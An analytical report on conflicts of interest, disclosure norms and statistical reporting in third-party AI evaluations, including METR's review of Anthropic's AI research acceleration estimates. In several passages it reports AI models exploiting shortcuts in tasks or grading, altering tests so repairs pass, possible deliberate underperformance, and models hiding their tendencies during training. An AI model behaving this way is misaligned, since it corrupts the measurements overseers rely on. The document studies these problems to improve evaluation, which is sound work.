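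Perplexity still has advantages. It changes smoothly and takes little compute to measure, and a company can't raise it by choosing a favourable number of attempts. But both companies would be subject to the limit, so neither is a disinterested judge of the measure. Outside researchers could test Kaplan's objection by training models to the same perplexity with different amounts of reinforcement learning and comparing what they can do.

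### What AEF-1 forbids and what evaluators must disclose

The main attempt to write rules for outside evaluators is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a network of twelve organisations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to AEF-1, and METR has since reported on its own work against it. So evaluators helped to write the rules that readers use to judge them. They know better than most people where the pressure on evaluators comes from, but they also had a reason not to ban their own sources of money and staff.

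The AI Evaluator Forum added to these terms in September 2026 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which applies to evaluators who work inside companies that build the most advanced models. The table combines the letter with the parts of AEF-1 quoted or described in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

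| Tie | Rule | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The tested company controls the evaluator's organisation or finances | Forbidden | AEF-1, 2.2 |
| A rival of the tested company owns shares in the evaluator | Disclose | AEF-1, 2.4 |
| Staff on the evaluation also work for the tested company or a direct rival | Disclose | AEF-1, 2.4 |
| Other potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Disclose | AEF-1, 2.4 |
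| The evaluator has no conflict-of-interest policy | Must publish one and follow it | AEF-1, 2.3 |
| A leading AI company owns or governs the evaluator | Forbidden | Letter |
| Payment depends on the findings | Forbidden | Letter |
| The evaluator has other significant business with leading AI companies | Forbidden | Letter |
| Someone else has the final say over the report | Forbidden, apart from limited redactions | Letter |

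As worded, the disclosure rule in 2.4 would allow a person to work for OpenAI while evaluating OpenAI's model, as long as the evaluator disclosed it. The evaluator's own policy would have to prevent this. Transluce's policy does, by removing anyone who works for a developer from evaluations of that developer's models.

The letter also permits a flat fee from the tested company. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings removes the direct reward for a good score, but an evaluator may still hope the company will hire it again.

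The ban on other significant business could exclude some large firms. Anthropic lists the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude models to business customers. Anthropic's definition of independence also rules out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic for much of its income, but the partnership looks like the kind of business the letter's ban covers. No published evidence shows that the partnership has affected an evaluation.

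Companies' contracts have not always met the letter's terms on editorial control. Anthropic's veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues went further than the letter allows, although the company didn't use it. The reviewers expected different terms in future. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information but could not stop METR from disclosing that Anthropic had done so.

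### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published the most detailed criticism of these arrangements in two blog posts. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), appeared on 28 November and looks at the Forum's members as a group. It argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities create evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether readers would trust an oil industry evaluator that had similar ties to BP and Shell.

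The comparison's point about public trust is fair, and Bak-Coleman says the concern is the structure, not anyone's intentions. But a map of connections can't show how strong each one is. A job someone left five years ago and a grant that pays half an evaluator's salaries would each appear as a line.

People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In the second post, on 3 December, Bak-Coleman went through the standard and found several gaps.

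AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the tested company or a direct rival. Someone who left the company last month, recently finished a consulting contract or is waiting for a job offer could answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples of conflicts of interest. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. A METR staff member who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job. One person on METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the answer to the checklist question about simultaneous employment was no.

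Bak-Coleman's link for the last example leads to the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR seems to have disclosed the job talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. The standard's general sentence on potential conflicts would cover the talks on any ordinary reading. METR's policy, as quoted in the first post, also has a broader test. Staff write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether an outside "reasonable person" would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published them.

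Even so, Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist, because busy readers will look at the answers, and a "no" to a narrow question looks like a statement that there are no conflicts of interest. The Forum could fix this by asking about the past four years and about any discussions of a job since the evaluation began.

The second gap is that AEF-1 forbids control by the tested company but doesn't expressly forbid control by its competitor. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. They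 also don't show that the investment has affected Goodfire's findings.

Requiring only disclosure is defensible for an investor with a small stake, who may have no influence, but much less so for one with control. If Anthropic could appoint Goodfire's management, readers would have good reason to doubt Goodfire's report on OpenAI, however clearly Goodfire disclosed the tie. Adding a few words to clause 2.2 would extend it to direct competitors too.

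AEF-1's rules on relatives are also narrow, dealing with direct shareholdings of a spouse, partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator with their father's money. While he is testing her company, she offers him a job. No specific question on the checklist would catch any of this. Christiano's board seat is a real example of a different gap, because a seat on a nonprofit's board need not come with shares. A full list of everyone's relatives and friends would be intrusive and probably incomplete. METR's reasonable-person test handles such cases better, although METR decides for itself what a reasonable person would think.

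Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop companies from using future access to pressure evaluators. The Forum's letter tries to address this by calling for companies to protect evaluators from retaliation and for funding that continues even after unflattering findings. But a company can always say it chose a different evaluator for other reasons, and the evaluator it passed over would struggle to prove otherwise.

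The last objection is that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The best way to test this is to look at evaluators' own funding policies.

### How much company money to accept

METR has the strictest policy on cash. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. But the companies also give METR free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Any evaluator needs tokens to test a company's model, but the tokens METR uses for other work save it money, so they are closer to a donation.

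METR's published rule on donations doesn't mention investors. METR lists support from Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and support recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic named both men as investors when it announced its 2021 funding round. METR and Anthropic each published a list, but readers have to compare the two to find these ties. The lists don't show whether either man still holds his shares or how much of METR's income came from each source.

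Transluce allows more kinds of funding and discloses more about it. Its policy lets it accept money from developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, though it had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It took no money directly from the companies.

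Those figures are unusually informative, but they leave out the number of donors. Losing a single donor who gives 32% of the budget would hurt much more than losing one of fifty who together give that much. The policy also counts donors as "developer employees" only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in March with a large shareholding and donated in April would not count, so the share of money from people with a stake in AI developers could be higher than 38%.

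These donors have mixed interests. An Anthropic employee with shares might prefer a good result for Anthropic and a bad one for OpenAI, but might also give to Transluce because they worry about AI and want it to be strict with every developer. Transluce also refuses funding that gives a donor editorial control, and states with each evaluation whether it has taken money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or employees of either.

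FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, instead caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total, according to *We are committed to transparency*. It has also turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. A cap is easy to check, and an evaluator can usually survive losing 10% of its income. But the cap applies to all developers together, so one company could provide the full 10%.

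METR bans donations from employees of AI developers, but its rule doesn't cover donations from investors, even though someone with a large stake in a developer can give more than a junior employee who donates a few hundred dollars. Evaluators could ask any donor who provides more than, say, 5% of the evaluator's income to declare stakes in AI developers, and publish the answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

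### Whether strict rules would leave enough evaluators

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. They have an interest in saying so, but the argument has some merit. Anthropic's post says that evaluators need to understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model hides its real tendencies during training. Few people have studied this closely, and many of them learned it at the companies whose models need testing. An evaluator with no ties to those companies but little expertise could easily miss a problem and give false reassurance.

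How many qualified evaluators remain under a conflict-of-interest rule depends on whom it excludes. Suppose 60 people can do a certain evaluation, and 30 of them have worked for one of three leading developers in the past four years, ten at each. A rule against recent employees of any of the three would leave 30 people. A rule that only stops people from testing their former employer would leave 50 for each company. A rule that only requires people to disclose their former jobs would leave all 60.

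Most of Bak-Coleman's objections are calls for better disclosure. Disclosure excludes nobody, so the shortage of experts does not answer these objections. The medical comparison supports this, because journals such as PNAS mainly require authors to declare their interests, and authors with conflicts can still publish.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for their medical guideline panels. Bak-Coleman notes that they count a tie to a company as a conflict of interest even if the company only makes a competitor to the product under discussion. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule. Someone who recently left OpenAI could explain how its systems work and suggest tests, while colleagues without that tie run the tests, decide what the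 results mean and approve the report.

It also makes sense to be stricter about ties that people can give up. An evaluator can sell shares, or agree not to discuss a job with the tested company until some months after the report, without losing any expertise. Disclosure and a limited role are more reasonable for past jobs and friendships, which nobody can undo. A ban on shares and job talks would still exclude some good people who would choose the shares or the job, but far fewer than a ban on everyone who has ever worked at a leading laboratory.

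Many checks don't need people from this small group. An auditor with no background in AI research could go through the logs and find out who paid for the test. Strict independence rules would be easiest to apply to that work. Looser rules could then apply to the few tasks for which almost everyone qualified has worked with the companies, such as judging whether a model is hiding its abilities.

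## What a report must contain so that others can repeat the test

An independent evaluator can still publish a score that nobody else can check or compare. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both advertised results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI used only the 477 tasks it had checked on its own infrastructure. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4, and it removed one of the model's tools between the two tests. A score of 80% on OpenAI's 477 tasks could mean anything from 76% to 81% on the full set, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23. The scores of leading models often differed by less than that range.

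Both companies disclosed these choices, so a careful reader could allow for them. Many published results come with much less information.

### What to disclose, and what it prevents

| The report should state | Otherwise the evaluator could |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and whether customers get it | Advertise the score of a model that nobody can use, as Meta did with Llama 4 |
| The test setup, including tools, prompts and safeguards | Give one model better tools than its rival |
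| Attempts per question and computing budget | Count the best of several attempts, or stop a dangerous model early |
| The number of questions, and any left out | Drop questions that the model got wrong |
| Who or what graded the answers, and who checked the grading | Use a lenient grader, or count answers that the model got by cheating |
| The margin of error | Present luck as a lead |
| Every full run, including other versions and setups | Publish the best of many |
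| Contamination checks, and what they would miss | Present remembered answers as ability |
| Who paid, and any other ties | Hide a reason to please the company |
| What the evaluator had access to, and for how long | Pass off a brief look as a thorough search |
| Who could edit or block the report | Let the company remove bad findings unseen |

The computing budget can greatly change a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the British AI Security Institute. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A report on such a test should say that the model might do better with a larger budget.

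The same guidance gives an example of why readers need to know about the grading. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People then read the runs and found that the model had achieved some successes by exploiting shortcuts in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

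Even the answer format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the older o1. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out that OpenAI had used a version with one correct option per question. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct options. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report. But a reader who relied on the tied scores would have underestimated o3 on a safety test, where a low score benefits the company.

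Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added results from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them.

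### Four sets of norms

Four voluntary documents between them cover most of the table, but none covers all of it.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. The group of eight includes staff from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research centre GovAI, and it consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit. For example, a report meets the minimum on uncertainty if it gives a margin of error, and earns full credit if it also states the number of runs. For full credit, the developer must also say which scores would point to a dangerous ability, and whether it decided this before or after running the test. All of this must be in the report itself, so a link to the benchmark's paper doesn't count. STREAM's checklist has no item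 on contamination, funding or editing rights.

*Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), deals mainly with the circumstances of a test. The group, mostly academic researchers, reviewed 25 papers and interviewed 10 experts. An audit card records who the evaluators are, what access, time and money they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. It should also give the point at which the result will be out of date, for instance when the developer trains the model further. The paper refers evaluators to other guidance for the technical details of particular kinds of test.

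In its May 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators, OpenAI asks them to say first what kind of claim a test is meant to support. To find out what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest setup they can. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. Reports should give the budget in detail, including the expected cost of one success if possible, and explain how the evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, contamination and deliberate underperformance.

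The guidance does not call for a margin of error, and it does not mention who paid for the evaluation or who could edit the report. The last two omissions are convenient for a company that commissions evaluations. The guidance's list of details is also "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and it does not specify who decides what is confidential.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. Besides the settings described in the first section, these evaluators should record the exact version of the test code, label every log as a debugging, tuning or final run, and keep a record of the settings they tried and dropped. None of the other three documents comes as close to recommending a list of all runs. However, the guidance covers what to record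 more than what to publish. It also leaves out how to interpret results, tests of safeguards and the special problems of testing agents. The network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British AI Security Institute (AISI).

In a companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute discusses publication in more detail and asks evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

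To cover the whole table, an evaluator could use STREAM for the test itself, OpenAI's list for contamination and cheating, and Audit Cards or AEF-1 for money and access. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy STREAM and still describe a bad test. However, readers would then have the information they need to see that the test is bad.

### How real reports score

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, scored three reports from spring 2025 against it. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. The reports came out before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have written them to fit it.

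At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. Counting partial credit, OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19. Between them, the three reports met 16 of the criteria, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of the test setup, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

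Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on nine features, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and who had chosen and paid the evaluators (0.15). Only three reports included anything on that last feature, mostly about the people who had taken the test for comparison. Reports by METR and the government institutes also scored zero on it, so developers weren't the only ones leaving it out. METR now discloses much more, and the scores may be out of date for others too.

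*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey but also the least detailed. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The missing setting was usually the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published a result. The outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

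These figures may overstate the problem. Some models don't let users set a temperature, and many of the results came from leaderboards, which can omit settings that a company published elsewhere. But someone who sees only the leaderboard still lacks those settings.

### A thin claim, rewritten

Suppose that Avocet, an invented company, announces: "Heron 2 is the best model for repairing software, with 60% on RepairTest." A version that follows the norms could read like this:

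> Avocet tested the version of Heron 2 now on sale (3 November 2026), with its normal safeguards, on RepairTest, a public set of 212 software faults. It left out 12 faults whose test environments would not start. Heron 2 repaired 120 of the other 200 in one attempt each, or 60% (95% range 53–67%). If the 12 count as failures, the score is 57%. Heron 2 had a command line and a file editor but no internet access. It could use up to 2 million tokens per fault and ran out on nine of them, so a larger budget might raise the score. RepairTest's automatic tests accepted 123 repairs. Two engineers read them all and rejected three in which Heron 2 had changed the tests. Avocet chose the prompt using 40 separate faults. It ran the full test once on this version and once on each of two earlier versions, which scored 51% and 55%. A search of the training data found the text of four faults, all of which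 Heron 2 repaired. Without them, the score is 59%. The search would not have found paraphrases. With the same setup and checks, a rival model called Osprey repaired 108 of the same 200 faults (54%). Heron 2 alone repaired 16, and Osprey alone repaired four. Avocet tested no other rivals. Avocet paid for the test and ran it with its own staff, some of whom own shares in the company. They had full access to Heron 2 but could use Osprey only through its public interface. Avocet's marketing department edited this text but could not change the figures. The prompts, the logs and the result for each fault are public.

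This no longer supports the original headline, because Avocet tested only one rival. Avocet can say that Heron 2 did better than Osprey on these faults, but not that Heron 2 is the best model. Readers can also see which choices to dispute, such as leaving out the 12 faults. Avocet could still be lying about the number of runs, for example, but it has now made a specific claim that an auditor with access to its records could disprove.

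### How much a six-point gap proves

If the 200 faults are a random sample, the formula from the first section, √(p(1−p)/n), gives Heron 2's 60% a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and hence the 95% range of 53% to 67% in Avocet's report. The formula is an approximation, and it is less accurate with few questions or with scores near 0% or 100%. For a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right, the Canadian institute gives a range of 74% to 89%, whereas the formula would give 76% to 90%.

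Now suppose an outsider had tested Osprey on a different random sample of 200 faults and got 54%. Each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gap between them would have a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points. Two equally good models would score at least six points apart about 22% of the time, so a gap of this size is weak evidence that Heron 2 is better.

Avocet's comparison is much more precise because both models worked on the same faults, which reduces the standard error of the gap from 4.9 points to 2.2. An unusually easy sample would have helped both models, so it can't explain the gap. The models both succeeded or both failed on 180 of the faults, so the whole gap comes from the other 20, where Heron 2 succeeded on 16 and the other model on 4. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to succeed on any of these 20, and a split at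 least this uneven would happen only about 1.2% of the time.

The same two totals could come from much weaker evidence. If the models had differed on 80 faults, with Heron 2 better on 46 and worse on 34, it would still have led by 60% to 54%, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the evaluator publishes the result for each question.

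Results for each question also help explain why repeating a test on the same model gave a different score. If nearly all the lost points come from tasks that need a certain tool, the tool probably failed in one of the runs. For a private benchmark, the evaluator can publish the results under shuffled question numbers, which reveals neither the questions nor the answers. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also fit a statistical model to the results to estimate how hard each question is and how much each source of variation contributes.

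### Who repeats the tests

The easiest way to repeat a test is to grade the saved answers again, which shows whether the grader made mistakes. Running the model again with the same setup shows how much its results vary. The International Network notes that results can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how providers process requests in batches. Running the model with a different setup shows whether the claim depends on the original setup.

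Organisations such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI rerun popular benchmarks after a model's release. They generally test many models in the same way, so their scores are easier to compare across models than the companies' own. But they usually don't reproduce the setup behind a company's headline score, so a lower result, like Epoch's for o3 on FrontierMath, is weak evidence that the company misreported its own.

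Government institutes can test for dangerous abilities that others can't safely investigate, and sometimes do so before a model's release. They also test models that are already public. NIST lists a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities by the British and American institutes.

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the 5% threshold is the same however many questions a benchmark has, but differences in setup probably explain many of them.

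Developers can also test each other. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions on a test of how often models make up facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests.

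Each company applied tests that the other had not designed, which is an advantage over self-assessment. But neither checked a score that the other had published. Each also knew its own models much better than the other's, so its tests may have suited its own models better. A stricter exchange would have each company rerun the tests behind the other's headline results, working from the published description. If the rival's engineers couldn't do this, the description would be incomplete.

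### A common test runner

Reruns after release usually come too late to affect the first headlines. Some researchers therefore want third-party test runners, shared across companies, to produce the first score. A developer would send its model to the runner a week or more before release, and the runner would publish the results on release day. The runner would use the same questions, tools and number of attempts for every company. Companies could also give the runner their private tests to try on rivals' models without publishing the questions.

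The main technical objection to a standard setup is that one setup doesn't suit every model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking tasks when the software around it summarizes its earlier work. A standard setup without this feature would produce scores that understate the model's ability. The runner could test each model with both the standard setup and the company's own, and publish both scores.

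The US government has started something similar on a small scale. NIST says its AI Technology Evaluation, the programme of tests on hidden data, aims to "serve as a neutral 3rd party" for tests. It began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which are very different from the coding and reasoning benchmarks in most companies' announcements. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually. CDO Magazine reports that organisations can submit private data to find out how leading models perform on it.

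If one organization ran the tests for every company, it would remove differences in setup, but a company could still ask for only the tests on which it expects to do well, or submit several versions and release the best. The organization would need a fixed list of tests and a rule that it publishes every result. It would also have to check that the company sells the same model it submitted. Since any mistake it made would affect every company's score, it should publish its setup and logs so that others can repeat its work.

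A shared format for results would bring some of the same benefits at less cost. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes one called Every Eval Ever, which has about 230,000 results so far. It can show differences in setup, but only if evaluators fill in the settings.

### Keeping some details secret

A full report could leak test questions into training data, or help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. These risks are a good reason to withhold some details, but most items in the disclosure table, such as the number of questions, the margin of error and the name of a donor, are harmless.

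Evaluators can give different readers different amounts of detail. The Canadian institute distinguishes between the public, the developer, and trusted bodies such as government institutes. The public might learn how experts wrote and checked a set of questions about biological weapons, and see a made-up example. A government institute could receive the questions themselves. The developer would get a detailed account of any weaknesses in its safeguards so that it could fix them, but might not get the test questions.

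STREAM lets a company black out the dangerous parts of an example question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a series of steps. Publishing one question would do little to contaminate a test of that size.

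When a company leaves out sensitive details, STREAM still counts the criterion as met if the company has shown them to an independent body and the report includes a relevant statement from that body. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for test methods that a company considers commercially valuable. The evaluator could also publish a hash of the withheld file, so that a later inspector could tell whether the file had been changed.

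Under this arrangement, readers must trust the independent body instead of the company. The body's statement is much more credible if the body could choose what to inspect and was free to disagree publicly.

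## What outside auditors can see and publish

Outsiders rarely get to compare a company's public statement with the private estimate behind it. METR could do so in 2026 because Anthropic let it read the private version of the company's August risk report. Part of that report estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. To report this, people at Anthropic had to choose measurements, calculate a figure and write a sentence about it, so the same four requirements of an honest result apply to it as to a benchmark score.

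### A speed-up of just under two

If AI speeds up AI research, new models arrive sooner and people have less time to find each one's faults. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this risk. It wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

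Anthropic was less definite in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR used figures from the private version to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are measurements meant to give early notice of a change. The result was 1.97, and METR suggested that Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling it roughly two.

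Both descriptions fit 1.97, but that is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure a research speed-up that precisely. Anthropic can fairly reply that its best estimate was below two and that it suspected even that was too high. Still, a reader of the public sentence might have guessed 1.3, and couldn't have known that Anthropic considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. Anthropic could have written "probably a little under two, possibly more" without telling its competitors anything useful.

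METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR disagreed about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed by that date.

METR had also agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's previous report, from February, but found the evidence for it inadequate. That report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, that would change the result by five percentage points, and someone reading only the summary would never notice. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests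 of Claude Opus 4.6, persuaded it that the risk was very low.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR published a much larger investigation on the same day as its review of the August report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, and mostly used its free tokens to analyse the data.

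Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

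The published part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

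A ratio like this depends heavily on the scores around the break. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year for the 19 months before October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If the models of October 2025 were three points better than their scores, the earlier rate rises to 11.9 points a year, the later rate falls to 16, and the ratio drops to about 1.35. METR fitted a trend to many models, so one bad score would matter less, but the same problem arises if a whole group of scores is too low. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. It gave two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

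*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Including unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend. METR dated each unreleased model from when most employees could start using it, so that it could be placed on the same timeline as released models.

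### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, but said this was very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

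The 80% figure helps to relate METR's result to Anthropic's public sentence, because the two use different comparisons. METR compared today's progress with the past, and Anthropic compared its research with what it would achieve without AI. Call the past rate 1 and today's rate 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without it would run at 1.2, so AI makes progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Anthropic could therefore be progressing twice as fast as before while AI speeds it up by less than two. But the past rate already included some help from AI, so the true effect of AI may be larger. (METR's 1.97 came from a separate calculation.)

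Staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls on the company's chat system, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can write an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for it to run, and many experiments lead nowhere.

### What a reader can verify

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR disclosed that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

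Readers can still check some of the published analysis. They can rerun benchmarks on the released models. They can also see how far the result depends on METR's assumptions, because METR published its alternative estimates even though some weakened its conclusion.

For the unreleased models, readers depend on METR, which depended on Anthropic's records. METR could compare the scores with other internal data and ask staff about them, but it didn't rerun the tests. An error in Anthropic's records could therefore have passed into the assessment unless it conflicted with something else METR saw.

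Readers also can't easily rule out from the published data that Anthropic trained its models on material close to the benchmarks. This wouldn't change the growth rate if it added the same number of points to every model's score, but it would explain part of the acceleration if Anthropic had done more of it since October 2025. Readers would need Anthropic's list of training environments to find out.

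The overall judgement is the hardest part to check. From the benchmark analysis alone, a reader could reasonably believe that progress had barely sped up, since the lowest estimate is 1.1. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a passage Brinsa quotes, it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

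Evaluators' own interests matter more when they don't publish all their evidence. One person on the assessment was discussing a job at Anthropic, which METR seems to have disclosed. Other researchers could have checked the analysis for signs of bias if METR had published all its evidence, but without it they can only decide how much to trust the team.

Anthropic had reasons to want either answer on whether AI development was accelerating. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome fast progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, so the finding was also awkward. We can't tell from the public text whether the redactions made the evidence of acceleration look stronger or weaker.

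### Vetoes, redactions and the right to mention them

METR worked under several different arrangements in 2026, which gave companies different powers over what it published.

| METR's work | What companies could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's February reports, published in March and May | Anthropic could revise its own report after the version METR first reviewed | Both versions of each review, and how they differed |
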